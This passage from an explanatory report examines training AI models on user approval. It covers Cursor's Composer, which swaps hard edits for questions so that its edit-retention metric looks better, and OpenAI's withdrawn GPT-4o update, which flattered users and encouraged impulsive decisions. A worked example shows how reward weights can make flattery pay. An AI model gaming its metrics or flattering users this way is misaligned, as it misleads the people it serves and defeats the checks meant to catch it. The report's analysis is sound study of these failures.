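This exploit could also have improved one of the measures in the A/B test. Suppose a model makes 60 easy edits, 90% of which stay in the code, and 40 hard edits, half of which stay. Then 74 of its 100 edits stay, or 74%. If it replaces 20 of the hard edits with questions, 80% of the remaining edits stay, but the user ends up with only 64 lasting edits. A company that tracks the quality of edits should also track their number.

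For a later model, Cursor added a form of self-distillation to its RL. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that when a rollout contains hundreds of tool calls, a single bad one has little effect on the final reward. The developers therefore insert a short hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder of which tools are available, and compute the model's probabilities with the hint in its context. They then train the model without the hint toward those probabilities, for that turn only. The method closely resembles that of Kleine Buening and colleagues, except that the hints come from the developer instead of a user. Cursor applied it to communication and coding style as well as to tool calls, but gives no figures for the effect of this method alone.

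SpaceX has since completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product is now called Grok Build.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

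OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in more detail that the company trains its ChatGPT models with SFT on good answers from people and other models, then with RL on combined rewards for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believes that the new reward and other changes in the update together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

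OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. A small example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main reward and 0.3 higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, flattery pays when

$$0.3\,w>0.2\,(1-w)$$

that is, when $w$ is above 0.4. Setting $w$ to 0.3 would therefore be safe. Now suppose another change makes the main reward less sensitive to flattery, so that the gap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.1. The threshold drops to 0.25. That change is also safe by itself if the weight on ratings is 0.2, but with a weight of 0.3 flattery pays, and RL will reinforce it.

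The tests before release didn't stop the update. Its results on OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used as a reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would pass it.

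OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process and has said that concerns about behavior can block a release even when the A/B results look good. Cursor later reported that it caught the problem with Composer by monitoring the share of responses that contained edits, a metric that was not part of the reward.

The GPT-4o episode is the best-documented case of a widely used model becoming worse after training on its users' approval. It is consistent with the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which models learned to please simulated users at the expense of the truth. But it wasn't a controlled experiment, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent training data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The episode also isn't evidence against RL in particular, since SFT on answers with a thumbs-up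 would also favour agreeable ones.

### The missing comparison with SFT

An A/B test compares two models over the same period, so it rules out explanations such as a change in the kind of people using the product. For Composer, it is good evidence that the new version did better on the chosen measures, if enough users took part. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or describe the other model in the test. If the other model was the version from before the training, the gains could come from RL or from training on recent data by any method. Neither Cursor nor OpenAI reports results for SFT on the same users' accepted answers, updated just as often.

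The size of the improvement is hard to interpret without the original rates. If 10% of conversations contained a dissatisfied message and the 3.13% is a relative change, the rate fell to about 9.7%. Companies also choose which results to publish, and they have many to choose from when they produce several versions a day.

The phone company could run the missing comparison itself. It would start three copies of its assistant from the same weights, leave one unchanged, and update one by rejection-sampling fine-tuning and the other by RL, using the same customers' questions on the same schedule. It would then assign customers at random to one of the three copies.

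The number of conversations needed to compare the copies depends on what is measured. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a fall in dissatisfied messages from 10% to 9.7% takes about 150,000 conversations for each copy, and the fall could still come from a more charming manner rather than more accurate bills. Checking the bills with the script measures accuracy more directly, and about 3,300 bills for each copy would be enough to detect a rise in the share of correct bills from 90% to 92%.
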